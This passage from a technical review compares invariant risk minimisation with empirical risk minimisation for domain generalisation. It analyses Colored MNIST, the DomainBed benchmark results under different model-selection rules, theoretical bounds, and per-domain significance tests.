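Their experiment with Colored MNIST has the same explanation. They replaced the source domain where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time by one where it agrees 50% of the time, using about 3,000 images per domain. The results on the reversed domain were:

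| Method | Sources at 90% and 80% | Sources at 90% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRMv1, dummy fixed at 1 | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| IRM, dummy also trained | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

IRMv1's lead over ERM shrank from 14.5 points to 0.6. In the second setting, colour agrees with the label 70% of the time on average, so it is less predictive than the digit, which agrees 75% of the time. Two domains with 70% agreement each would give pooled ERM the same training distribution with no shift between them. With enough data, ERM should rely on the digit in either case. Its score of 49.5% suggests that it hadn't fully learned to do so from about 6,000 images.

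Zheng and Teng also offer a general theorem, but its proof has a serious gap. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for telling similar distributions apart, but treats that minimum as a maximum. Fano's inequality allows a low error when domains are well separated but does not guarantee one.

Zheng and Teng's separate claim that ERM finds the invariant predictor when the causal relationship is stable also needs a stronger condition. The claim holds in linear regression if the noise in the target is unrelated to all the inputs. This is a case of covariate shift, and the result agrees with Ahuja and colleagues. The claim fails if one of the inputs is an effect of the target, as in Zheng and Teng's opening example.

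### Guarantees for small samples

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, studies ERM with an added penalty on the size of the model. The penalty discourages complicated functions and does not compare domains, so the paper says nothing about how many samples IRM needs. For $m$ source domains with $N$ examples each, its main bound is

$$R_{\mathrm{target}}-\hat R_{\mathrm{source}}\ \le\ \left(\frac{2\sigma^2\kappa^2}{\lambda mN}+\beta^*\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2mN}}+2\sqrt2\,M\,\bar d.$$

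The left-hand side is the expected loss on the target domains minus the average training loss. On the right, $\lambda$ is the weight on model size, $\sigma$ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and $\kappa$ limits the size of the features. $\beta^*$ is the smallest achievable change in training loss when a source domain is replaced, $\delta$ is the failure probability, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. The last term contains $\bar d$, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target domains. This distance is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.83.

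More data and a larger $\lambda$ shrink the first term but not the last. The loss is between 0 and $M$, so the left-hand side can never exceed $M$, and the bound is uninformative once $\bar d$ is above 0.354. On the original Colored MNIST, $\bar d$ is about 0.57 and the last term alone is 1.6 times the largest possible loss, so no number of images would make the bound informative.

Even the first term offers limited reassurance, because a very large $\lambda$ can close the gap between source and target by making the model nearly constant, so that it predicts badly in both. Zheng gives no theory for choosing $\lambda$ and assumes a class of functions, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, that may not describe a deep network. The proof also rescales the error threshold on only one side of a probability inequality, so the stated rate doesn't follow.

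*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026), a companion paper, argues that the number of examples ERM needs per domain falls as the number of domains grows, but only down to a minimum. Its proof assumes that one shared model can do at least as well on the training data as separate models fitted to each domain. This assumption fails when two domains have opposite labels, because separate models can be perfect while any shared model is wrong half the time on average. The paper's bound for new domains also includes a distance between source and target that more data does not reduce.

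### A few labels from the target domain

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ERM often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. The source domains may not reveal which features are invariant, and the invariant features may predict poorly in the particular target domain. Some labelled target data makes both problems easier, but ERM and IRM have none in the standard comparison.

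Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with a list of candidate feature sets, each of which might be invariant. For a disease, one candidate might contain only its causes, and another might add a symptom that may or may not be stable. Their method trains a predictor for each set on the source data and uses the target labels to combine the predictors. If the best candidate's risk is lower than the others' by at least $\Delta$, the number of target labels needed is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, as long as the source data are plentiful and the inputs don't shift too much. Ordinary cross-validation may need a number proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. They also prove that with too few target labels for the size of $\Delta$, no method can reliably match the better of two candidates, even with unlimited source data.

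Large shifts tend to widen the gap between the predictors, so choosing between them takes fewer labels when the choice matters most. In the example with three spurious features, a handful of labelled examples from the new domain would show which of the two predictors fails there, which the source domains could not show.

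## DomainBed: how tuning changes the gap between ERM and IRM

DomainBed is the standard comparison of ERM and IRM on ordinary images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built it because earlier papers had used different networks, data sets and tuning, so nobody could tell which of these had caused a difference in accuracy. They ran fourteen methods on seven image collections under the same conditions, training 58,000 models in total. ERM came out slightly ahead of IRM on average, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how one chooses the hyperparameters.

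### One protocol for fourteen methods

| Collection | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three colour schemes | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Six rotation angles | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | Four photograph collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
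| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

For each method and held-out domain, the procedure has four steps:

1. Split every domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings and train a model with each on the large parts of the source domains.
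3. Choose one of the 20 models with a fixed selection rule, using only the small parts.
4. Measure the chosen model's accuracy on the large part of the held-out domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole procedure three times with new splits, starting weights and randomly drawn hyperparameters. Their standard errors therefore include variation from the hyperparameter search, which most earlier papers ignored. On the five datasets not based on MNIST, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the large ImageNet dataset, and used the same random crops, flips and colour changes for every method.

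### Three ways to choose among twenty models

Source-domain selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on validation images from the source domains. This is reasonable if the held-out domain resembles the sources. As on Colored MNIST, it works poorly for IRM because it penalises the lower source accuracy that IRM allows by design.

Leave-one-domain-out selection imitates the real task by testing models on a domain they weren't trained on. If three source domains remain after one is held out, it trains three extra models for each combination of settings, each on two of the sources, and tests each model on the remaining one. The settings with the best average result are then used to train a final model on all three sources. This method assumes that the source and held-out domains are like random draws from one population of domains. But the validation models are trained on one fewer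 domain than the final model. This reduces the training data, and for IRM it also changes which shortcuts the method can exclude, and the best penalty weight for two domains may be wrong for three.

Oracle selection uses labelled images from the held-out domain. To limit the advantage this gives, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz evaluate each combination of settings on those images only once, at the final checkpoint, which rules out early stopping. The results may be too optimistic because of the labels or too pessimistic because of this limit.

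Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete without a rule for selecting models. Each rule depends on an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones, and we cannot determine from the data which assumption is right.

### The averages, with and without Colored MNIST

These are the accuracies in the final version of the paper (ICLR 2021), averaged over the held-out domains in each collection:

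| Collection | Source: ERM | Source: IRM | Leave-one-out: ERM | Leave-one-out: IRM | Oracle: ERM | Oracle: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 57.8 | 67.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 63.0 |
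| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 41.4 | 41.2 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 33.5 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 66.9 |

ERM leads IRM by an average of 1.2 points under source-domain selection, mostly because of DomainNet. Over the other six collections the gap is about 0.25 points, and IRM is ahead on three of them. IRM's standard error on DomainNet is 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 for ERM, so IRM's result there probably depended heavily on which settings the search drew. IRM's deficits on PACS and DomainNet are each about 2.5 times their standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three repetitions.

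Colored MNIST has a large effect on the oracle average because IRM's accuracy on it rises by almost 16 points when model selection changes from source-domain to oracle. On the other six datasets, ERM's average lead over IRM is 1.5 points with source-domain selection, 2.0 with leave-one-domain-out selection and 3.7 with oracle selection. Changing from source-domain to oracle selection, which uses labels from the held-out domain, raises ERM's average on these six datasets from 69.1% to 70.5% but lowers IRM's from 67.6% to 66.7%.

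Oracle selection uses test labels but can still make IRM worse, probably because it is restricted to final checkpoints. IRM applies its full penalty only after a warm-up, so an early checkpoint may be close to an ordinary ERM model, while the final one has usually trained under the penalty for longest. Only source-domain selection can choose the early checkpoint. Chance may also play a part, since IRM's standard error on DomainNet rises to 5.1 points under the oracle.

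The Colored MNIST results support the common defence of IRM that it would do well if its settings were chosen properly. On the other six datasets, IRM trailed ERM even with settings chosen using test labels.

The first version of the paper, released by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in 2020, covered nine methods and 45,900 networks. ERM and IRM averaged 67.0% and 66.0% with source-domain selection, 63.8% and 62.9% with leave-one-domain-out selection, and 68.9% and 69.2% with oracle selection. IRM was slightly ahead with oracle selection in 2020 but 1.8 points behind in the final version.

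Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule, and that no improvement was statistically significant. The first claim is slightly too strong, because CORAL, which pushes features from different domains towards the same mean and covariance, beat ERM by 1.8 points in their leave-one-domain-out results. IRM ranked twelfth of fourteen methods with source-domain selection.

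### How much of the search is really a search over IRM

IRM has two settings that ERM lacks, the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the length of the warm-up. The search draws $\lambda$ (default 100) from 0.1 to 100,000 and the warm-up length from 1 to 10,000 steps, both uniformly on a logarithmic scale. IRM and ERM share the other settings, which are the learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay.

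Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that most of the methods can match ERM because some settings, such as a penalty weight of zero, make them behave like it. The lowest weight in IRM's search range is 0.1, but in the earlier calculations with cows and coloured digits even a weight of 10 changed little. One sixth of the draws are below 1, so a search of 20 trials includes three or four such weights on average and has less than a 3% chance of including none. If weights below 1 also have little effect on photographs, nearly every IRM search includes at least one model that is close to an ERM model.

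A near-tie between ERM and IRM is weak evidence that the IRM penalty does no harm, because source-domain selection tends to reject models that noticeably lose source-domain accuracy in becoming invariant. The "IRM" model it selects may have been trained with almost no penalty.

IRM is also at a disadvantage because ERM has 20 trials to find a good learning rate, while only three or four of IRM's trials have a very weak penalty. A good learning rate may also be paired with a ruinous $\lambda$. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that running more than 20 trials did not improve results significantly, so the short search is probably not the main reason for IRM's lower average. It could still matter on DomainNet, where results varied widely between repetitions.

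### DomainBed's ERM is domain-balanced

At every training step, DomainBed's code gives the method an equally sized batch from each source domain. The default is 32 images per domain, and for the photographic collections the search tries sizes from 8 to 45. ERM in DomainBed therefore weights the source domains equally, although the paper introduces ERM with the usual average over all examples in a single data set.

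This is the right baseline for judging IRM because any difference between the two methods must come from the penalty, the search, or chance.

But DomainBed did not test pooled ERM. In the earlier regression, switching from equal weights to size-based weights could raise or lower ERM's error on a held-out domain, and in one case it changed which method had the lower error. DomainBed's 66.6% is therefore not evidence about merging several hospitals' records into one file and training on the result. Equal batches also repeat images from small domains more often, which gives a large network more opportunities to memorise them. If one domain has nine times as many images as another, each image from the smaller domain appears nine times as often in training.

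Such small batches also make IRM's penalty, which has no counterpart in ERM, very noisy. With 32 images per domain, each half of a split batch has only 16, and $\lambda$ multiplies the resulting noise by up to 100,000.

### Better recipes for ERM

One reason DomainBed's ERM did well, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, is that it used a ResNet-50, while some of the published results it beat came from the smaller ResNet-18. With data augmentation in both cases, switching from the ResNet-18 to the ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy over the five collections not based on MNIST from 58.0% to 63.3%. IRM with the ResNet-50 averaged 61.6% on the same collections, so the gain from the larger network was about three times the gap between ERM and IRM.

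Teterwak and colleagues developed ERM++, which also tunes the length of training and the starting weights, and averages the network's weights over training. They report a gain of more than five points over earlier ERM baselines on five DomainBed datasets with a ResNet-50.

None of these changes involves comparing domains, and most could also be applied to IRM. Comparing ERM++ with DomainBed's IRM scores would therefore mix the effect of IRM's penalty with training improvements that only ERM received.

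### Better recipes for IRM

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, tried to improve the other side. They noticed that nearly all work on Colored MNIST had copied a detail of the 2019 experiment, which computed each training step from the full set of 50,000 images. They retrained seven variants of IRM with batches of 1,000. The accuracies below are averages over several test domains:

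| Variant | Full batch | Full batch with sharpness-aware training | Small batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| IRMv1 with a trainable classifier | 65.4% | 67.0% | 68.4% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 67.8% | 68.4% |
| Average of all seven | 67.0% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

Sharpness-aware training looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. It helped, but using smaller batches helped more. Zhang and colleagues argue that the randomness of small batches lets training escape poor solutions.

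Small batches improve IRMv1 by only 1.2 points over full batches, but they cut the apparent gap between the best and worst of the seven IRM variants by more than half, from 2.5 points to 1.1. Even smaller batches would not necessarily be better for IRM, because the noise in the penalty grows as batches shrink. A batch of 1,000 is still far larger than DomainBed's batches of photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also object to testing on a single domain, even a very different one, because a model can do well there without being invariant. The choice of test domains also changes IRM's lead over ERM, which was 50 points on the reversed domain alone. If one draws straight lines through the 2019 scores and averages over domains where colour agrees with the label 10% to 90% of the time, ERM gets about 55% and IRM about 69%, a lead of about 14 points.

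Model size also complicates the comparison. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that many IRM variants generalise poorly in large, deep networks, and two of their seven variants, Bayesian IRM and sparse IRM, perform better with large models. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, which helped ERM so much, may therefore have helped IRM less. DomainBed compared the two networks only for ERM.

Zhang and colleagues' own variant, BLOC-IRM, starts from an earlier method that gives each source domain its own classifier and combines them into an ensemble. BLOC-IRM instead requires the classifiers to agree, so a single classifier can be used on new domains. They report that it beat the existing IRM variants in nearly all their settings, which included PACS, VLCS and photographs of faces. However, a better version of IRM may still do worse than a well-tuned ERM, and the small-batch results are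 a reason to check first whether the older variants were trained equally well.

### IRM as a baseline in later work

Many later papers include IRM only as a baseline for some newer method. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, compare ERM and IRM on four of DomainBed's collections, with a ResNet-50 and source-domain selection. Their results differ from DomainBed's in a revealing way:

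| Collection | ERM, DomainBed | ERM, Nguyen and colleagues | IRM, DomainBed | IRM, Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 81.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 38.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 41.6 | 33.9 | 30.6 |
| Average | 59.8 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 52.2 |

ERM's average is the same in both papers, but IRM's is about five points lower in the newer one, which widens the gap between them. On Terra Incognita, IRM goes from 1.5 points ahead of ERM to 8.5 points behind. Nothing about ERM or the images explains IRM's lower scores.

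Nguyen and colleagues describe their baselines as "reported or reproduced" with code compatible with DomainBed. They list the loss weights for their own method, but not the penalty weight for IRM or the number of settings they tried. Their IRM scores don't match DomainBed's final results under any selection rule, so they must come from other runs. Poor tuning is the most obvious explanation, but it is unproven. Until someone reports the penalty weights used, these scores are weak evidence that IRM is eight points worse than ERM on OfficeHome or Terra Incognita.

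In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues show how much a penalty weight can matter by varying the weight of an invariance penalty on one split of PACS. Their penalty pushes images of the same class towards the same distribution of features in every domain, whereas IRM's is meant to make the distribution of labels given the features the same. Accuracy on the held-out domain was 89.2% without the penalty, 91.7% at a weight of 0.01, 84.1% at a weight of 1, and 16.1% at a weight of 10. Guessing among seven classes would give about 14%. Raising the weight from the best of these values by a factor of 1,000 thus brought accuracy close to chance, and DomainBed's search range for IRM spans a factor of a million.

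They also prove that requiring invariance across more domains can reduce but never increase the information about the label that the best representation keeps, because each additional domain adds a restriction and removes none. But this result concerns the source domains. In the Gaussian example with three spurious features, the additional restrictions finally removed the shortcut, so the lost information was what IRM should have discarded.

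### Choosing a checkpoint in 540 training runs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, studied how to choose which checkpoint to keep from a single training run. They trained ERM, IRM, V-REx, CORAL and group DRO on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, saving 51 checkpoints in each of 540 runs. The usual rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the source domains. They instead compared all checkpoints within half a percentage point of that accuracy and kept the one whose predicted probabilities were most reliable on source validation data.

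The table gives the average number of checkpoints within half a point of the best, and the change in log loss on the held-out domain when their rule replaces the usual one. Each row covers 36 runs. Log loss penalises confident mistakes, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Collection | Method | Checkpoints near the best | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
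| OfficeHome | ERM | 4.0 | +0.35 | −0.044 |
| | IRM | 2.1 | +0.09 | −0.007 |
| PACS | ERM | 7.4 | −0.69 | +0.019 |
| | IRM | 3.0 | −0.30 | +0.006 |
| Terra Incognita | ERM | 4.8 | +0.53 | −0.025 |
| | IRM | 1.9 | +0.28 | +0.023 |

The new rule changed the gap between ERM and IRM by less than half a point in each collection, and not always in the same direction. Averaged over all five methods on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. Among checkpoints within half a point of the best, source accuracy barely predicted which would do best on the held-out domain, with rank correlations of −0.05 on OfficeHome, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on Terra Incognita.

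IRM has fewer checkpoints near its best accuracy, which suggests that its accuracy fluctuates more during training. Its predicted probabilities fluctuate far more than ERM's. Among the IRM checkpoints with near-best accuracy on OfficeHome, the best and worst log loss on the held-out domain differed by 11.4 on average, compared with 0.12 for ERM. Guessing evenly among the 65 classes gives a log loss of 4.2, so some of these IRM checkpoints must have been extremely confident in wrong answers. Qiao and Low's analysis, in which a large penalty makes the loss on single examples oscillate, may partly explain this.

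The study also gives an idea of what happens when nobody tunes the penalty. Liu and colleagues averaged results over DomainBed's default settings and two random draws, instead of selecting one of the three. ERM scored almost the same as with DomainBed's full search, with 65.8% on OfficeHome and 46.2% on Terra Incognita, against 66.5% and 46.1%. V-REx, whose penalty weight has the same search range as IRM's, scored 57.6% and 40.5%, against 66.4% and 46.4% in DomainBed.

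The breakdown by method gives IRM's changes but not its accuracy, which can only be estimated roughly. The five methods averaged 60.9% on OfficeHome. If CORAL and group DRO did as well as in DomainBed, IRM averaged only about 46%, compared with 64.3% after a full search. ERM is clearly much safer to use without tuning than methods whose penalty weight ranges over six orders of magnitude. A comparison that tunes both methods equally little will therefore favour ERM.

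A few of these runs probably never applied IRM's full penalty, because training lasted about 5,000 steps and about one in thirteen warm-ups drawn from DomainBed's range is longer than that.

Averaging weights improved accuracy more than choosing a checkpoint did. In a separate set of 180 runs on OfficeHome, Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of several checkpoints and recomputed the network's normalisation statistics. Mean accuracy over the five methods rose from 60.9% to 62.6%. This is the same kind of general improvement as in ERM++, and it was not limited to ERM.

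### How Lopez-Paz sees the problem

Lopez-Paz, who helped to invent IRM, also helped to build DomainBed, the benchmark on which IRM failed to beat ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use ERM, which they call "a safe contender", or CORAL, which had the highest average accuracy. They caution that a negative result holds only for the settings tested, and that every method for new domains relies on an assumption about what stays the same across domains, which the source data cannot confirm.

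"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" also questions whether the datasets are realistic tests. Someone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons rather than train only on photographs. The paper's first version suggests that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label is right for a given image. If so, the shift in the other six datasets is covariate shift, which gives IRM's constraint little to correct, and IRM's penalty can still make training harder.

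In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz still treats invariance as a guide to what is true, but he calls the practical IRM problem "doubly underspecified" because training covers only some of the possible environments and each contributes a finite number of examples. He describes IRM's purpose as discarding every correlation specific to an environment. A shortcut may survive if it looks stable across the few environments used in training. A stable relationship may also appear to vary when there are few examples, and a strong penalty may then suppress it.

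More images from the same places help only with the shortage of examples, not the shortage of environments, which affects tuning as well as training. Liu and colleagues give a short proof of this for choosing between checkpoints. Suppose two checkpoints label one image differently. A new domain could consist entirely of that image with the first checkpoint's label, or entirely of that image with the second's. The source data are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only source data must pick the same checkpoint in both, and that choice will be wrong in one of them.

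## DomainBed results one held-out domain at a time

DomainBed's averages hide large differences between held-out domains. IRM matches or beats ERM on all four VLCS domains, but ERM beats IRM on all six DomainNet domains. The table gives the accuracies that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report for source-domain selection, with standard errors over three repetitions. The last column shows each gap divided by its standard error.

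| Collection | Held-out domain | ERM | IRM | IRM minus ERM | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Caltech101 | 97.7 ± 0.4 | 98.6 ± 0.1 | +0.9 | 2.2 |
| | LabelMe | 64.3 ± 0.9 | 64.9 ± 0.9 | +0.6 | 0.5 |
| | SUN09 | 73.4 ± 0.5 | 73.4 ± 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | VOC2007 | 74.6 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 0.9 | +2.7 | 1.7 |
| PACS | Art | 84.7 ± 0.4 | 84.8 ± 1.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Cartoons | 80.8 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 1.1 | −4.4 | 3.5 |
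| | Photographs | 97.2 ± 0.3 | 96.7 ± 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| | Sketches | 79.3 ± 1.0 | 76.1 ± 1.0 | −3.2 | 2.3 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera L100 | 49.8 ± 4.4 | 54.6 ± 1.3 | +4.8 | 1.0 |
| | Camera L38 | 42.1 ± 1.4 | 39.8 ± 1.9 | −2.3 | 1.0 |
| | Camera L43 | 56.9 ± 1.8 | 56.2 ± 1.8 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| | Camera L46 | 35.7 ± 3.9 | 39.6 ± 0.8 | +3.9 | 1.0 |
| DomainNet | Clip art | 58.1 ± 0.3 | 48.5 ± 2.8 | −9.6 | 3.4 |
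| | Infographics | 18.8 ± 0.3 | 15.0 ± 1.5 | −3.8 | 2.5 |
| | Paintings | 46.7 ± 0.3 | 38.3 ± 4.3 | −8.4 | 1.9 |
| | Quick drawings | 12.2 ± 0.4 | 10.9 ± 0.5 | −1.3 | 2.0 |
| | Photographs | 59.6 ± 0.1 | 48.2 ± 5.2 | −11.4 | 2.2 |
| | Sketches | 49.8 ± 0.4 | 42.3 ± 3.1 | −7.5 | 2.4 |

ERM leads on eleven of these eighteen domains and IRM on six, with one tie. Without DomainNet, IRM leads on six and ERM on five, about the split one would expect from two copies of the same method. ERM leads on all four OfficeHome domains, by 0.2 to 3.7 points, but none of those gaps is larger than 1.3 standard errors.

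### How large a gap has to be

Take the cartoons in PACS, where ERM scores 80.8% and IRM 76.4%. The standard error of the gap combines the two methods' standard errors:

$$\sqrt{0.6^2+1.1^2}=1.25,\qquad \frac{80.8-76.4}{1.25}=3.5.$$

With many repetitions, a gap of two standard errors would be significant at the 5% level. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of the standard error, so the threshold is higher, at about 2.8 standard errors if both methods vary equally and 4.3 if all the variation comes from one of them. For the cartoons it is about 3.1, and ERM's lead is just significant. The gap on DomainNet's clip art is 3.4 standard errors, but nearly all of the variation there comes from IRM, so the threshold is about 4.2. No other gap in the table reaches even 2.8. One significant gap in eighteen comparisons is unsurprising, since identical methods would produce 0.9 on average.

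The looser threshold of two standard errors would give eight apparent wins, seven for ERM and one for IRM. Chance alone would produce two or three.

A lead on one held-out domain can appear even when ERM is compared with itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the PACS experiment for ERM with 100 random hyperparameter settings instead of 20. With source-domain selection, accuracy on art rose from 84.7% to 86.6%, a gap of 2.1 standard errors, while accuracy on the other three domains fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points. IRM's lead on Caltech101 is also about 2 standard errors.

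Five of the eight "wins" are on DomainNet, and they are not independent evidence. If IRM's errors on the six DomainNet domains were independent, the standard error of its six-domain average would be about 1.3. The reported figure is 2.8, close to the mean of the six individual standard errors, so IRM's results on the six domains must have risen and fallen almost together, probably because each repetition tried the same random settings on all of them.

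Even so, IRM probably does perform worse than ERM on DomainNet. With a standard error of 2.8, no repetition of IRM on clip art can have scored much above 55%, so all three IRM repetitions scored below all three ERM repetitions. If the two methods were identical, their scores would still split this completely one time in ten. In separate runs by Nguyen and colleagues, IRM also scored far below ERM on DomainNet.

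### The leads depend on the selection rule

If IRM had found something stable in a particular domain, we would expect its lead over ERM there to persist when the selection rule changes. The table shows IRM's accuracy minus ERM's under each of the three rules.

| Held-out domain | Source-domain selection | Leave-one-domain-out selection | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS: Caltech101 | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
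| VLCS: LabelMe | +0.6 | +3.4 | −1.2 |
| VLCS: SUN09 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| VLCS: VOC2007 | +2.7 | −6.0 | −1.2 |
| PACS: art | +0.1 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| PACS: cartoons | −4.4 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| PACS: photographs | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| PACS: sketches | −3.2 | −3.7 | −4.4 |
| Terra Incognita: L100 | +4.8 | +12.3 | −2.9 |
| Terra Incognita: L38 | −2.3 | +2.8 | +0.5 |
| Terra Incognita: L43 | −0.7 | −3.5 | −3.0 |
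| Terra Incognita: L46 | +3.9 | −12.5 | −4.6 |

ERM leads under all three selection rules on three of these twelve domains (the photographs and sketches in PACS, and camera L43), while IRM does so on none. If each result were a coin toss, we would also expect one method or the other to win under all three rules on three of the twelve. The significant gap on cartoons disappears under leave-one-domain-out selection.

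On DomainNet, by contrast, ERM outperforms IRM on all six domains under every model-selection rule. Its average lead is 7.0 points with source-domain selection, 7.1 with leave-one-domain-out selection and 13.3 with oracle selection.

A method may lead on a single test domain because a feature helps only there. Colour, for example, might be useful for paintings and useless for pencil sketches, so a method that discards it would do worse on the paintings but not on the sketches. None of the DomainBed experiments tests this. The explanation is most plausible for the sketches in PACS, where ERM leads by 3.2 to 4.4 points under every rule, but it is a poor one for VOC2007 or camera L46, where the leading method changes from rule to rule.

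### Does the size of the domains explain the pattern?

DomainBed samples equally from every source domain, so larger domains get no extra weight in the objective. Size could still matter in other ways, since holding out a large domain leaves fewer different images to train on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give only the total number of images in each collection. For VLCS, PACS and DomainNet, the domain counts in the standard releases add up exactly to those totals. The last column shows the rank correlation between the held-out domain's size and the accuracy difference (IRM minus ERM) under source-domain selection.

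| Collection | Images per domain | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Caltech101 1,415; LabelMe 2,656; SUN09 3,282; VOC2007 3,376 | 0.2 |
| PACS | Photographs 1,670; art 2,048; cartoons 2,344; sketches 3,929 | −0.6 |
| DomainNet | Clip art 48,129; infographics 51,605; sketches 69,128; paintings 72,266; quick drawings 172,500; photographs 172,947 | −0.1 |

With four domains, a correlation of −0.6 could easily be due to chance. DomainNet provides the best test because it has almost the same number of quick drawings and photographs. Holding out either leaves about 414,000 images for training, yet ERM's lead is 1.3 points on the drawings and 11.4 on the photographs.

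ERM's accuracy predicts these gaps much better. IRM reaches between 80% and 89% of ERM's accuracy on every DomainNet domain, so it loses the most points where ERM scores highest. Such similar ratios suggest that the IRM networks were generally worse at recognising the 345 kinds of object. A shortcut that worked in some domains and failed in others would probably make the ratios vary more.

### Is it the wrong kind of shift for IRM?

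The near-ties on the smaller collections may reflect covariate shift, which gives IRM's constraint little to correct. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this by measuring two kinds of shift. Diversity shift comes from features that occur only in the source domains or only in the held-out domain. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but relate differently to the label. To estimate these shifts, they trained a network to identify an image's domain from the image and its label, then compared the distributions of the features it learned.

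| Collection | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |

The results fit the explanation, because IRM was designed for correlation shift and Colored MNIST is the only collection here with much of it. But correlation shift can be measured only on features that occur in both the training and test domains, and PACS and Terra Incognita have few of these. Their zero scores for correlation shift may partly reflect this lack of overlap, which would also leave IRM with little to compare. The estimates are also rough, because one collection of medical images got a diversity shift of 1.07 when both measures should run from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues did not measure VLCS.

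They also reran ERM and IRM with the smaller ResNet-18, using DomainBed's search ranges for IRM and source-domain selection. ERM scored 81.5% to IRM's 81.1% on PACS, 63.3% to 63.0% on OfficeHome and 42.6% to 42.0% on Terra Incognita. In DomainBed, ERM led by 2.0 points on PACS and 2.2 on OfficeHome, and trailed by 1.5 on Terra Incognita. These gaps seem to depend on the training recipe at least as much as on the images.

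IRM had no clear advantage over ERM on two photographic tests that Ye and colleagues built with correlation shift, so a lack of such shift does not seem to fully explain why IRM fails to beat ERM on other photographs. The first test uses images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. Its measured correlation shift was 0.29, and with oracle selection ERM scored 87.2% and IRM 85.4%. The second uses images from the NICO collection, where the model has to distinguish animals from vehicles and the background is the shortcut. Its measured correlation shift was 0.24, and after selection on a separate validation domain IRM scored 73.3% and ERM 72.1%, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.6.

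In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) also use PACS to test a method that chooses which of three invariance conditions best fits the source domains. It picked IRM's condition when they held out photographs or cartoons, and a different one when they held out art or sketches. None of the conditions held exactly on any split. The choices also don't match DomainBed's results, since IRM's largest deficit on PACS was on cartoons, where the method had picked IRM's condition.

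A labelling rule that stays the same across domains can explain why IRM has no advantage over ERM, but not why it scores seven points lower on DomainNet. Under covariate shift, the two methods should approach the same predictor as the data grow, so the gap should be small on DomainNet, which is by far the largest collection.

### The cost of training under a penalty

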